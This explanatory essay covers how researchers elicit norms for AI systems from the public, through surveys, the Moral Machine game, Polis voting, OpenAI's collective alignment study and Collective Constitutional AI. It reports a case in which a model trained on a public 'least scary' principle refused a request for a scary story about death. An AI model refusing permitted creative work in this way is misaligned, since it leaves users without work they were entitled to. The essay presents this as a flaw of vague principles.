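# Eliciting norms for AI systems from the public: methods, assumptions and differences between groups

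## What is norm elicitation, and where do its results go?

Norm elicitation means asking people directly how an AI system ought to behave and recording their answers in a form that developers can use, such as a list of rules or a scoring guide. Most of this work concerns chatbots that run on large language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude. A few studies deal with moral choices that people delegate to machines, such as which patient should receive a donor kidney or what a self-driving car should do when it cannot avoid a crash. Somebody has to settle such questions before a system goes into use, and engineers have no special authority to do so alone.

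### Norms, values and preferences

Suppose a study participant sees two possible chatbot replies to a user who asks whether abortion should be legal. One sets out the main arguments on each side, and the other argues for legal abortion. She ranks the balanced reply higher. Her ranking is a preference, meaning that she puts one option above another, with or without a reason. The balanced reply may have been better written, or she may oppose abortion and would have been satisfied with a one-sided reply that took her side.

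If she explains that a chatbot owes everyone fair treatment whatever their politics, she has named a value, a general ideal that gives reasons for norms but does not settle a particular case. Here, another participant could reply that being fair to the user means answering a direct question directly. A norm is a rule about how an agent ought to behave in a particular kind of situation, which members of a group hold and expect others to hold. "A chatbot should not take sides on a contested political question unless the user asks it to" would be a norm if enough people held it and expected it of each other. Schwerzmann and Campolo (2025) write in *Desired behaviors* that norms "embody and operationalize values".

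OpenAI has a rule much like this one. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company wants its models to approach questions objectively by default. A user can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that wish from a guess about what the user would like to hear. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) had already described the aim as objectivity "with the user in control". Participants in STELA, a Google DeepMind study with four communities in the United States, similarly wanted chatbots to refrain from expressing personal opinions. OpenAI's rule and this one give the same result unless a user says that she has read both sides and wants to know which is right. Ranking two sample replies would probably not reveal which rule a participant had in mind.

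*STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) adopts the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account of norms as "behavioural rules supported by a combination of empirical and normative expectations". An empirical expectation is a belief about what other people do, and a normative expectation is a belief about what other people think one ought to do. People stand in a queue because they see others doing so and because they know that pushing in would annoy everyone. Someone who sees the whole crowd pushing in will soon do the same, even if the crowd still approves of queues.

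This standard is hard to meet for chatbots. ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022, developers keep changing how their models behave, and few people can know what their neighbours think a chatbot should say about abortion. Settled expectations may not exist yet, in which case a participant who offers a rule is proposing a norm rather than reporting one. *Values & Norms To Align AI*, a discussion paper from the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI), includes unsettled questions such as whether the reasons that apply to someone acting on another person's behalf still apply when an AI agent acts instead. Schwerzmann and Campolo, following the philosopher Georges Canguilhem, hold that norms gain their force when a state of affairs disappoints people. If that is right, people may discover what they expect of a chatbot mainly by watching one get it wrong, which is a reason to show participants sample replies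 as well as asking them in the abstract.

### Specifying, inferring and asking

Asking people is only one way to obtain norms for an AI system. Bergman and colleagues distinguish it from specification and inference.

In specification, developers write the rules in advance. Human labellers may then use the rules to judge which of a model's replies is better, or the model may apply them itself. Fortune (2026) describes the second approach at Anthropic, the company behind Claude. In a training method called Constitutional AI, the model uses written principles to critique and revise its own responses.

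In inference, a model learns norms from people's choices rather than from written rules. Labellers repeatedly pick the better of several replies, and developers turn the picks into a reward signal that makes the favoured kind of reply more likely. If the labellers happen to favour balanced answers about abortion, the model will tend to give them without anyone having decided that it should.

Norm elicitation asks people directly what norms AI systems should follow, so others can inspect their reasons as well as their choices. This requires more of participants, because they need articulacy, which is the ability to put what they care about into words that others can act on. How much their answers count depends on their agency, meaning their power over the process.

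The three overlap a good deal in practice. A rule that participants propose becomes a specification once a developer adopts it, and rankings from a study can be used for inference. Even a written rule reaches the model indirectly. As Schwerzmann and Campolo point out, developers cannot program "be truthful" into a language model, so they use the value to guide people who produce examples and then train the model on those examples.

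Asking the public what it wants from a technology is much older than chatbots. Value-sensitive design, a school of research that began in the 1990s, aimed to bring the values of the people a technology affects into the design process. Bergman and colleagues list focus groups, structured interviews, citizen juries and workshops among the participatory techniques designers have used since. They also warn that such exercises can be extractive, with communities giving their time to improve a product that mainly benefits its developer. Public-input experiments on language models began in earnest in 2023 with Collective Constitutional AI, in which members of the American public wrote and voted on principles for a chatbot. OpenAI followed with pilot studies of around 1,000 people, which its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes as groundwork for much broader public input.

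### The steps of an elicitation

Every elicitation involves choosing participants, what to show them and how they answer, then interpreting the answers, combining them and applying the result. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) aimed to compare public views with the Model Spec, the company's ruleset for its models. It is a useful example of these steps because OpenAI published its choices and a fairly frank list of their weaknesses.

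Researchers recruit participants in roughly three ways. A representative sample matches a population on listed traits such as age and education, as in an opinion poll. A purposive sample consists of people from a group that the researchers want to hear from, such as the four communities in STELA. An opt-in sample consists of volunteers, such as users who accepted an invitation on their screen. OpenAI's roughly 1,000 participants lived in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. They varied widely in age, education and use of AI, but were not a representative sample of the world or of any one country. All of them could read English, which OpenAI names as a source of bias. For example, Indians who read English are not representative of the country on a question about Indian politics.

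The next part of a study is its stimuli, the things participants see and judge. OpenAI had each participant review between 5 and 20 invented prompts, without asking them to read the Model Spec. The researchers picked prompts for which people might reasonably disagree about the best response. Each prompt came with four replies. The researchers generated three of them to cover a range of realistic opinions, and the fourth came from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of the time. The choice of prompts strongly affects the results. Someone who wants a chatbot to stay neutral on abortion may not want it to be neutral at all on whether vaccines cause autism, so a study that included only one of these prompts would yield a different rule about taking sides depending on which one it included.

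The answer format determines whether researchers collect preferences, values or norms. OpenAI's participants ranked the four replies, explained their choices (in their native language if they wished), scored ready-made rubrics and wrote their own. A rubric is a list of criteria for scoring a model's reply to one prompt. The rankings record preferences, so values and norms can appear only in the explanations and rubrics. A ranking also doesn't show whether the top reply was good or just the least bad of the four. Participants judged each behaviour in isolation, so in OpenAI's example they could favour permitting erotica without having to weigh it against children's safety.

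Most of the guesswork lies in interpreting the results. To find where the public's views differed from the Model Spec, OpenAI built a "Model Spec Ranker", an AI model that ranked the same four replies according to the Spec. The team then tried two ways of turning disagreements into new rules. In the automated version, a model proposed changes to the Spec and kept those that brought the ranker's rankings closer to participants' rankings. In the other version, a researcher read the answers and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher concluded from one conversation that participants would want a chatbot to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated version missed. OpenAI did not show participants the final proposals, so nobody knows whether they would have agreed that the proposals reflected their views.

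Participants agreed with the ranker about 80% of the time on average. This figure measures agreement with one model's reading of the Spec, and the ranker's earlier training on human preference data may have pulled its rankings towards the public's. Disagreements with the ranker clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Participants are likely to disagree with each other on these topics too, so the method of combining their answers matters. OpenAI worked with preferences that were common across the crowd and left disagreement among participants for future research. If participants split almost evenly on whether a model should give a verdict on abortion, that method produces no rule, whereas a majority vote produces a rule that nearly half of them reject.

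The last step is to apply the results. OpenAI's internal reviewers weighed each proposal against the company's safety policy, its product plans and risks that the data could not show, such as whether a more permissive rule would make mass political manipulation easier. They adopted some changes, deferred others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. OpenAI adds that changes to higher-authority rules are less likely to succeed, so participants had a much better chance of changing a default setting than a firm limit.

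### Where the results go

The results most visibly go into a ruleset, a list of written rules for an AI system, which developers also call a constitution or a specification. Other results become rubrics that a person or another model can use to score individual replies. Rankings and written reasons can become training data, and OpenAI released its participants' answers publicly for other researchers to use. Some results go to governments as policy advice, and SCAI argues that a good part of them belong there. It says the world as a whole should decide a few minimal norms, comparable to basic human rights, while nation-states or bodies like the European Union should decide more substantial ones. Companies and individuals should then choose only within those bounds.

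For now, companies choose most of the norms for AI systems, and their employees write them. OpenAI (2024) published the first draft of its Model Spec in May of that year. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can propose a change, dozens have contributed text, and a group from across the company approves the final version. Public feedback is one of four regular reasons for revision, along with problems that staff notice, changes in safety policy, and new products or capabilities. The document combines hard rules, which no user or outside developer can override, with defaults, which they can. Objectivity on political questions is one of the defaults. The model's tone may shift with the conversation, but its stance changes only in response to an explicit instruction.

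On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models increasingly need good judgement in situations their instructions do not address. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company is also asking the public where they disagree with the balance it has struck. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, remarks that few people would object to any of the five values but that they frequently conflict, so the real content is in the trade-offs. Useful public input would therefore have to concern norms for particular situations.

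*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) names Amanda Askell as its primary author and credits several Claude models among the contributors. Anthropic's constitution is written primarily for Claude, whereas OpenAI writes its Spec mainly for human readers. Apart from a small set of hard constraints, Askell and colleagues generally prefer cultivating good values and judgement to setting strict rules. They worry that training on narrow rules has side effects. A model that learns always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this does not serve the person, might also learn that it cares more about covering itself than about helping. This makes the results of norm elicitation harder for Anthropic to use, because they are usually short rules. OpenAI can add such a rule to the Spec almost unchanged, while Anthropic would first have to work out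 the reasons behind it.

Outside input to the constitution has come mostly from specialists. ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* mentions experts in law, psychology and philosophy. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes conversations with scholars, clergy and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, which the company hopes "might inform" the constitution, among other things. One of these sessions led to an experiment in which Claude could call up a brief reminder of its ethical commitments during a task, and misaligned behaviour fell markedly on several internal tests. These consultations give little idea of what the general public would ask for.

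Microsoft published its own rulebook in September 2026, adding to a growing number of such documents. It is less clear who may change them. The legal publication Lawfare left open whether outsiders who examine Claude's constitution will ever have meaningful authority to amend it. Schwerzmann and Campolo argue that the practice of aligning models with values itself keeps decisions about what behaviour is desirable out of democratic debate. Public-input exercises only partly answer this objection, because staff at both OpenAI and Anthropic still make the final decisions.

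## What do surveys with fixed answers measure?

A survey with fixed answers shows every participant the same options and counts how many choose each one. Researchers can question thousands of people this way in a few days, without having to read and interpret each answer. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, note that studies of moral choices for machines usually ask people to choose between two options. The resulting percentages can reflect only what the answer format allowed people to express, even though they look like public opinion on how a machine should behave.

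### Ratings, rankings and forced choices

The participant described earlier compared two chatbot replies about legal abortion, one balanced and one arguing for a side. On a rating scale, she would score how good each reply is, or how much some feature of it matters to her. OpenAI used both rankings and ratings in its 2025 study, where participants rated possible criteria for a reply from −10 to 10. In *CoVal*, a dataset built from the same participants' answers, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) explain that the sign shows whether a model should do what the criterion describes or avoid it, and the size shows how much the participant cares.

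Ratings can therefore record strength of feeling, as well as indifference, if she gives both replies the same number, and dislike of everything on offer, if both numbers are low. But people use numbers differently. One person may give a 9 where another with the same opinion gives a 6, and someone who gives every reply a 9 has told the researchers very little. The middle of the scale is also ambiguous, since it might mean "I don't mind", "I don't know" or "it depends who is asking".

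Ranking three replies avoids differences in how participants use numerical scales, because everyone has to use first, second and third place once each. But rankings don't record how much better one reply is than another. A participant who finds two replies almost equally good and the third appalling can give the same ranking as one who sees equal gaps between them. Unless the survey allows ties, a participant who is indifferent has to make up an order.

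A forced choice makes the participant pick one of the options given, with no way to decline or answer "equal". It is quick and easy to understand, and it suits cases where the machine also has to act, whatever people think. But the recorded answer is the same whether a participant loved the reply she picked or believes that the chatbot should not discuss abortion at all. Researchers can add a "neither" or "treat both equally" option, but some people may choose it to avoid the effort of deciding. None of these formats records reasons unless the survey adds a text box.

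### From choices to scores

Researchers can compare two replies by counting votes. With dozens of replies, no participant can judge every pair, so researchers need a way to place all the replies on one scale. The standard tool is a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry described in 1952. AI developers also use it to turn labellers' picks into a reward signal for training.

The Bradley–Terry model gives each option a score. The log-odds of choosing A over B equal the difference between the two scores:

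ln [ P(A over B) ÷ P(B over A) ] = score of A − score of B

Here P is a probability and ln is the natural logarithm. If A and B have equal scores, the odds are 1 to 1, so people choose each half the time. If A leads by 1, the odds are about 2.7 to 1, so people choose A about 73% of the time. If A leads by 2, they choose it about 88% of the time.

Suppose that 100 people compare the balanced reply about abortion, the one-sided reply and a refusal to discuss the subject, two at a time. The balanced reply beats the one-sided reply by 75 to 25. Those are odds of 3 to 1, and ln 3 is 1.099, so the balanced reply's score must be 1.099 higher. The one-sided reply beats the refusal by 60 to 40, which gives odds of 1.5 to 1 and a difference of 0.405. If the researchers set the refusal's score at 0, the one-sided reply gets 0.405 and the balanced reply gets 1.504. These scores predict that the balanced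 reply will beat the refusal by odds of 4.5 to 1, or about 82 to 18.

Now suppose that the balanced reply beats the refusal by only 60 to 40. No set of three scores can reproduce all three results, so the researchers use the scores that make the observed choices most probable, which are 0 for the refusal, 0.07 for the one-sided reply and 0.77 for the balanced one. These scores predict that the balanced reply beats the one-sided one by 67 to 33, the one-sided reply beats the refusal by 52 to 48, and the balanced reply beats the refusal by 68 to 32. Each prediction is about eight points off.

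People could easily answer this way without being confused. The fairness of the balanced reply stands out when the other reply is one-sided. A refusal doesn't take sides either, so fairness matters less in that comparison, and some people may prefer the refusal because it is shorter. This violates the model's assumption that people judge every pair on the same scale.

Scoring a reply by adding up features such as fairness, length and warmth also assumes fixed weights, meaning that each feature adds the same amount in every comparison and for every participant. But even one person's answers can vary. When Boerstler's team gave people the same kidney-allocation cases up to ten times over two weeks, participants changed their answers to controversial cases roughly 10–18% of the time.

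The last assumption is that the answers are independent. A ranking of four replies contains six comparisons, so a participant who ranks four replies to each of 20 prompts produces 120 comparisons. All 120 reflect the same person's habits and politics. Researchers who treat them as the judgements of 120 people will be far too confident in their scores.

Even when the model fits perfectly, its scores leave out things that a developer would want to know. The 75–25 result might come from 100 people who all lean towards the balanced reply but could live with the other, or from 75 people who would never accept the one-sided reply and 25 who would never accept the balanced one. The gap in scores is 1.099 either way, but making the balanced reply the default would suit nearly everybody in the first case and anger a quarter of users in the second. The scores also don't show whether any of the replies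 is acceptable. The model uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to all three changes none of its predictions.

### The Moral Machine

In the best-known forced-choice study of machine behaviour, *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) built an online game about a self-driving car that cannot avoid killing someone. Each screen showed what would happen if the car stayed on course or swerved, and the player clicked on the outcome that seemed preferable. In one case, the car's brakes have failed. If it stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it kills its passengers, a man, a woman and a boy.

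More than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories played the game, in ten languages, and made 39.61 million decisions. The researchers needed a crowd of this size because they wanted to study nine factors at once. A typical survey varies two or three such factors, and combining a dozen produces millions of possible accidents. The nine factors were humans or pets, staying on course or swerving, passengers or pedestrians, more lives or fewer, men or women, young or old, people crossing legally or jaywalkers, fit or less fit people, and high or low social status.

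To separate the factors, Awad and colleagues used conjoint analysis, a statistical method that estimates how much each feature changes the chance that people choose an option, averaged over everything else in the scene. Young characters' chance of being spared was 49 percentage points higher than that of old ones. When the two sides differed in age and one had to die, players therefore spared the young about three times in four. This is close to the 75–25 split in the abortion example and is ambiguous in the same way, because we cannot tell from the average whether most players leaned mildly towards the young or a large majority always saved them.

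The other very strong preferences were for sparing humans over animals and more lives over fewer. Players had weaker preferences for sparing women over men, fit people over less fit people, and executives over homeless people. The characters they spared most often were babies, little girls, little boys and pregnant women.

Some of the players' preferences conflicted with the only official guidelines at the time, issued by a German ethics commission in 2017. The commission put human life above animal life, as the players did, but it ruled out any distinction by personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues warned that a government that gave children no special status would have to explain why, and would face a strong backlash when a car sacrificed a child. They did not argue that governments had to follow the players' preferences.

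The researchers then grouped 130 countries by how similar their nine preferences were, and found three clusters. The Western cluster included North America and many European countries. The Eastern cluster included Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster included Latin American countries and some countries with French influence. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster than in the other two.

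All the players were volunteers who had come across the game and chosen to play it. Recruiting more people of the same kind makes the results more precise but does not remove this bias. Some of the national samples used to form the clusters were also small, and a hundred self-selected players are weak evidence about a country. The researchers included every country with at least 100 respondents and counted each country once, although the samples ranged from 101 to 448,125 people.

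Among the 492,921 players who filled in the optional questionnaire, no preference reversed direction with age, gender, education, income, politics or religion, so a different mix of players would probably have produced similar rankings. But these results leave out people who never played and those who stopped because they thought the question was a bad one.

### Adding a third option

Bigman and Gray (2020) argued in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that the game could hardly have found a preference for equality, because every screen made the player let one side die. They tested this by changing the answer format. About 2,350 people in the United States and Britain, in samples roughly matched to each country's population, answered questions about how to program self-driving cars. Each question covered one factor. One randomly chosen group had to pick between, for example,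 killing men to save women and killing women to save men. The other group could also answer that cars should treat the lives of men and women equally.

The group without the option of equal treatment gave much the same answers as players of the Moral Machine, and 87.7% of them saved women over men. In the group with that option, 97.9% chose to treat the sexes equally. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except whether to save more lives or fewer. About 80% chose it for age, where the game had found one of its strongest preferences.

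A developer who wrote a rule from the forced choices alone might see the 87.7% and conclude that the public wants cars to favour women, when almost nobody wants that. Bigman and Gray make the same point about race, which the game left out. If players had been forced to choose between Black and white pedestrians, their combined choices might have revealed a racial bias, but would not have shown that people want racist cars on the road.

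Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) accepted in their reply to Bigman and Gray that players could not state a preference for equality, but pointed out that players could still act on one. Someone who thought that cars should ignore age could ignore it in all 13 accidents of a session and decide on other grounds. If most players had done so, the age effect would have vanished. The game also measured how much weight each consideration has when it competes with others, which separate questions cannot measure.

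Their main objection was to the wording. The first two options in the new survey contained the word "kill", while the third mentioned only treating lives equally. An equally accurate version of the third option would have the car "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", which sounds much worse.

Bigman and Gray had foreseen part of this and ran a second study, with 843 Americans, in which the third option stated that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%), but not for obeying the law, where 53.1% preferred to spare the law-abiding. Awad and colleagues replied that the new wording had cut support for equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. Some of that drop may have come from the participants rather than the wording,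 because the second study used a convenience sample from an online work platform. Either way, the original wording cannot explain majorities of about 85% or more under the new one.

The reply also contained new data. After 13 accidents, the game had offered players a page with nine sliders, one for each factor, and 585,531 of them had used it. The age slider had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and players who wanted equal treatment could leave it in the middle. The most common slider answer was equal treatment for gender, fitness, passengers against pedestrians, and swerving against staying on course, all of which had been weak preferences in the game. It was also equal treatment for social status, where players' clicks had favoured the better-off. Awad and colleagues conceded that the clicks may have revealed a bias that players would not want a car to act on. But the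 slider answers still clearly favoured saving humans, larger groups, pedestrians crossing legally and the young.

One flaw in the slider test is that each slider started at an estimate of the player's preference based on their earlier choices, which could have anchored players to those choices. When the researchers looked only at players who had moved the slider in question, the pattern held. But that group would still include players who moved the slider only slightly, and they could have been anchored too.

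Both sides' data show that most people want cars to ignore gender and status when given that option. They disagree on age: about 80% of people chose equal treatment in one study, while responses in the other clearly favoured the young. The studies worded their questions differently, and one used matched samples while the other used volunteers. The slider users had also just spent 13 rounds deciding who should die, which may have accustomed them to treating age as a legitimate consideration. The data do not show which of these differences explain the disagreement.

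I think the more important difference is between a case and a rule.

Bigman and Gray asked how engineers should program cars in general, which is close to asking for a norm, whereas the game asked which of two particular outcomes was preferable. A player can choose to save the child every time and still object to a law that ranks citizens by age. In a third study, Bigman and Gray asked 993 people which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One considered only features of the situation, such as the number of lives, and 89.9% chose it over the other, which also considered age, gender and status.

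### OpenAI's ranking study

In OpenAI's 2025 study, participants ranked a fixed set of four chatbot replies to each prompt. Their rankings agreed about 80% of the time with those of the Model Spec Ranker, an AI model that applies the company's rules.

Hitzig and colleagues report that the invented prompts covered 12 principles of the Model Spec on which people could plausibly differ, including fairness, empathy, erotica and targeted political manipulation. OpenAI had its GPT-5 Thinking model grade how relevant each conversation was to each part of the Spec, so that agreement could be calculated for each part. Agreement was high on expressing uncertainty, not overstepping the user's wishes, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political, sexual and conspiracy content.

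The 80% depends on which model interpreted OpenAI's rules, and participants never saw those rules, so it is not the share of the rules that the public supports. OpenAI gives the example of a sentence saying that a model should generally fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum. Based on this sentence, one ranker might prefer a forceful one-sided essay whenever a user asks for one, while another might prefer an essay with a short note about opposing views. Both would be applying the Spec, but they would agree with different participants.

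The choice of replies matters as much. Suppose that researchers take four replies, which make six pairs, and count the pairs in which the participant and the ranker prefer the same reply. If two of the replies are obviously worse than the other two, the participant and the ranker will agree on four pairs. Even if they choose at random in the remaining two, they will agree on five out of six on average, or 83%. The same people and the same rules would produce a much lower figure if all the replies were reasonable.

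The mix of prompts has a similar effect. If agreement were 90% on honesty and 60% on erotica, a study with twice as many prompts about honesty as about erotica would report 80%, and one with equal numbers would report 75%. OpenAI chose contested topics, so including everyday requests for recipes and spreadsheet formulas would probably have raised the figure. The topics where gaps occur are more informative than the average, because they show which rules people would want to argue about.

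OpenAI divided the resulting proposals into clarifications, where participants wanted what the Spec was already meant to say but its wording was unclear, and changes of principle, where they wanted something the Spec did not allow.

OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) describes one clarification that OpenAI adopted, on political persuasion. The April version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) allowed "general persuasive political content" as long as it did not exploit the characteristics of a particular person or group. The October version (2025) allows political content for "an unspecified or broad audience" on the same condition, and adds that this applies whatever the topic. The practical effect seems small, because both versions give a persuasive speech for an election candidate as an example of a good reply.

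OpenAI set aside two requests that were more ambitious. Many participants wanted the model to write political content tailored to particular audiences, and a large share wanted it to write erotica for consenting adults. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI rejected the first because it risked individualised political targeting on a large scale, and deferred the second until it had done more research and product work. Under the October Spec, the model must still refuse to write posts that stir up young Britons against their government by playing on their money worries. OpenAI's *Political campaigning restrictions* also prohibit campaign messages for particular segments of voters, even if a human reviews each one before it goes out.

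In October, the Spec still did not allow erotica by default outside artistic, scientific and similar contexts. Like the April version, it mentioned that OpenAI was exploring ways to permit erotica in age-appropriate settings. Participants were therefore supporting a change that the company had been considering before it asked them.

Two other additions in October match the study's findings. One is an example in which the model writes a paragraph against "conversion therapy" for gay and trans people, with a note that the model may criticise pseudo-scientific practices. The other is an instruction to respond supportively to indirect signs of suicidal intent. The researcher who read participants' answers had concluded that participants would want this. OpenAI revises the Spec for several reasons at once, so the resemblance does not prove that the study led to either edit.

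The survey's format makes the refusal on tailored political content easier to defend than it may look. A participant who ranks a tailored message first shows only that she prefers it to three other replies to one user. The survey did not ask whether she would want every campaign in the country to be able to send such messages to millions of voters.

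## What happens when participants write the norms themselves?

Neither players of the Moral Machine nor respondents to Bigman and Gray's surveys could propose a rule of their own. An empty text box lets people write rules that a fixed set of options might omit, such as that a chatbot should stay neutral on abortion until the user asks for its opinion. Researchers then receive hundreds of statements, many of which overlap, conflict or make no sense. They have to decide which ones to merge, which to drop and how much agreement is enough, and those decisions can affect the final list as much as what people wrote.

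### Voting on each other's statements

Polis is a free web tool that leaves much of the sorting of statements to the participants. They see other people's short statements one at a time and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each. Anyone can add a statement, but nobody can reply to one. In *Polis*, Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) place the tool between the opinion survey and the focus group. Its best-known use was in Taiwan, where people discussed how the government should regulate Uber.

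The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups*, part of the documentation for Polis, defines an opinion group as a subset of participants who tend to agree with each other. To find these groups, the software records each "agree" as +1, each "disagree" as −1 and each "pass" as 0, and fills in missing votes with the average vote on that statement. It then places participants on a two-dimensional map, with those who vote alike close together, and divides them into two to five clusters. The software uses only votes, so age and politics have no direct effect on the grouping.

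Polis can then rank statements by a score called group-aware consensus. For each group, the software estimates how likely a member is to agree with the statement:

estimated agreement = (1 + number who agreed) ÷ (2 + number who voted)

The extra 1 and 2 matter only when there are few votes. If one person in a group has voted and that person agreed, the estimate is 2/3 rather than certainty. The score is the product of the estimates for all the groups:

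group-aware consensus = agreement in group A × agreement in group B × …

Suppose that 100 people vote on two rules for how a chatbot should discuss abortion, and the software sorts them into a group of 80 and a group of 20. Under the opinion rule, the chatbot should give its own view when a user asks. In the large group 76 people agree with this rule, but in the small group only 4 do, so it has 80% support overall. Under the both-sides rule, the chatbot should always set out the main arguments on each side. This rule has 56 supporters in the large group and 15 in the small one, or 71% overall, so the opinion rule wins on a simple count.

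Group-aware consensus reverses the order. For the opinion rule, the estimates are 77/82 (0.94) and 5/22 (0.23), which multiply to 0.21. For the both-sides rule, they are 57/82 (0.70) and 16/22 (0.73), which multiply to 0.51. The small group in effect blocked a rule that four people in five wanted. That seems an acceptable drawback for a default setting in a product that everybody shares, though the score also favours statements so bland that no group objects to them.

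The score also depends on how many groups there are. A statement with 85% agreement in every group scores 0.72 with two groups and 0.44 with five. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, recomputed the number of groups in 112 Polis conversations from the final votes and got the same number as the software in only 70. The software updates its previous groups as votes come in instead of starting afresh, so the number of groups it finds can depend on what happened earlier in the conversation. Gelauff doesn't claim that the recomputed numbers are better.

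Participants don't see the statements in a purely random order either. From 2018 to early 2025, Polis's formula gave popular statements a much better chance of appearing. After ten votes, a statement everyone had agreed with had 121 times the weight of an otherwise similar one everyone had disagreed with. A proposal that does badly with its first few voters may therefore never reach the people who would have supported it.

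### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an organisation that works on public participation in AI, used Polis to have members of the public write principles for a chatbot. The invitation read "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) believe that this produced the first language model trained with principles the public had collectively written.

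The 1,002 participants were a representative sample of American adults by age, gender, income and region, except that they had to have talked about generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months. Huang and colleagues added this filter because pilots without it had attracted more spam. They assumed it would not cause much bias, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by then, but the filter required much more than having heard of ChatGPT. The sample probably represents Americans who were already interested in AI better than it represents Americans in general.

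The researchers supplied 21 statements to start the conversation, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing principles. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before they could write one. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or 38 per person (the paper gives 34). Moderators then cut the statements to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and anything that new principles could not achieve. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity", for example, because the model had no way to report anything. This made sense for training the model, but it also discarded a norm that a participant had proposed.

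Participants fell into two opinion groups. The researchers ranked the statements by group-aware consensus and selected the highest-ranked ones until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. The cut-off was 0.723, which requires about 85% agreement in each group, so both rules in the abortion example would have fallen far below it. Most statements scored much higher than those two; the median was 0.70. The researchers then merged similar statements and turned each one into an instruction. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful."

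The public's list and Anthropic's shared roughly half of their concepts. The public put more weight on objectivity, easily understandable answers and the needs of people with disabilities. Anthropic's list had principles against giving the impression of medical authority and against content unsuitable for children, and the public's list had no close match for either. Two of the researchers' starting statements, one placing the common good above individual rights and the other placing individual liberty above collective welfare, did not make the public's list because the groups did not reach consensus on them. The method therefore left the model without guidance on a conflict that people cared about. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left all trade-offs between principles to the model.

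They then trained two versions of a language model that differed only in their principles. The versions did equally well on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, and human raters found them about equally helpful. On harmlessness, raters slightly preferred the version with Anthropic's principles, by a margin equivalent to winning 53 of 100 comparisons. The version with the public's principles showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a test for stereotypes, and the difference was comparatively large for disability.

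It is hard to tell how much of this improvement came from the public's norms. Over half of the public's principles encouraged good behaviour, while Anthropic's focused on discouraging bad behaviour and repeated some ideas several times. Anthropic might have achieved a similar improvement by rewriting its own principles in a more positive style.

Following the public's wish for impartiality made the model's answers to political opinion surveys 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this happened because the model more often declined to give an opinion. A chatbot that follows the public's rules may therefore give answers that are less representative of the public's opinions. But the model was more willing than the other version to answer factual questions. When asked whether the moon landing was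 faked, it explained why the landings were real, while the other version said it had no view.

The public's list also included "Choose the response that is least scary." When a user asked for a very scary story about death, the model with this principle refused, and the other model wrote the story. The person who proposed the principle may well have been thinking of threatening AI rather than scary fiction. Participants had voted on principles without seeing examples of how a model might apply them.

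In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) found that vaguer statements did not have broader support in two large public discussions, as they might if people read their own views into them. Vagueness seemed to weaken strong agreement rather than win over opponents. The researchers measured a rule's ambiguity by asking raters whether it permits each of a range of cases. The rule scores 0 for a case if all the raters agree and 1 if they split evenly. The raters were language models playing various people, and the researchers had compared them with human raters in only one domain, where the two sets of scores were fairly similar. Vagueness still causes problems when people have to interpret the rules. Dong and colleagues cite research in which different interpreters of the same AI constitution agreed only 73% of the time.

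Anthropic added a principle on respect for disability rights to the constitution of its Claude 3 models, and credited the principle to this research. The list that Huang and colleagues used for comparison is no longer in use. According to Fortune, Anthropic's 2023 constitution was a list of principles from sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and the company replaced it in January 2026 with the current document, which is much more discursive.

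CIP then built a tool that lets any community write its own constitution in the same way. CIP's *Community Models* describes trials with Sri Lankan journalists, Nigerian digital influencers and people returning to society after long prison sentences. Without any retraining of the model, the chatbot checks each draft reply against the community's principles and revises it before the user sees it. The former prisoners wanted their chatbot to send people to a lawyer before a parole officer, because standard advice can put them at risk. CIP thinks a panel of outside experts would probably have missed this.

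All three communities finished their constitutions but made little use of the chatbots. According to CIP, this is because people can already make a personal chatbot behave as they like by telling it to. Shared rules matter more for systems that individuals cannot adjust, such as a school district's AI tutors or a hospital's triage software. CIP also found that people easily agree on "be fair" or "be respectful" but have trouble saying what a chatbot should do differently as a result. It recommends that future projects start with specific cases in which existing models fail.

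### Criteria for particular prompts

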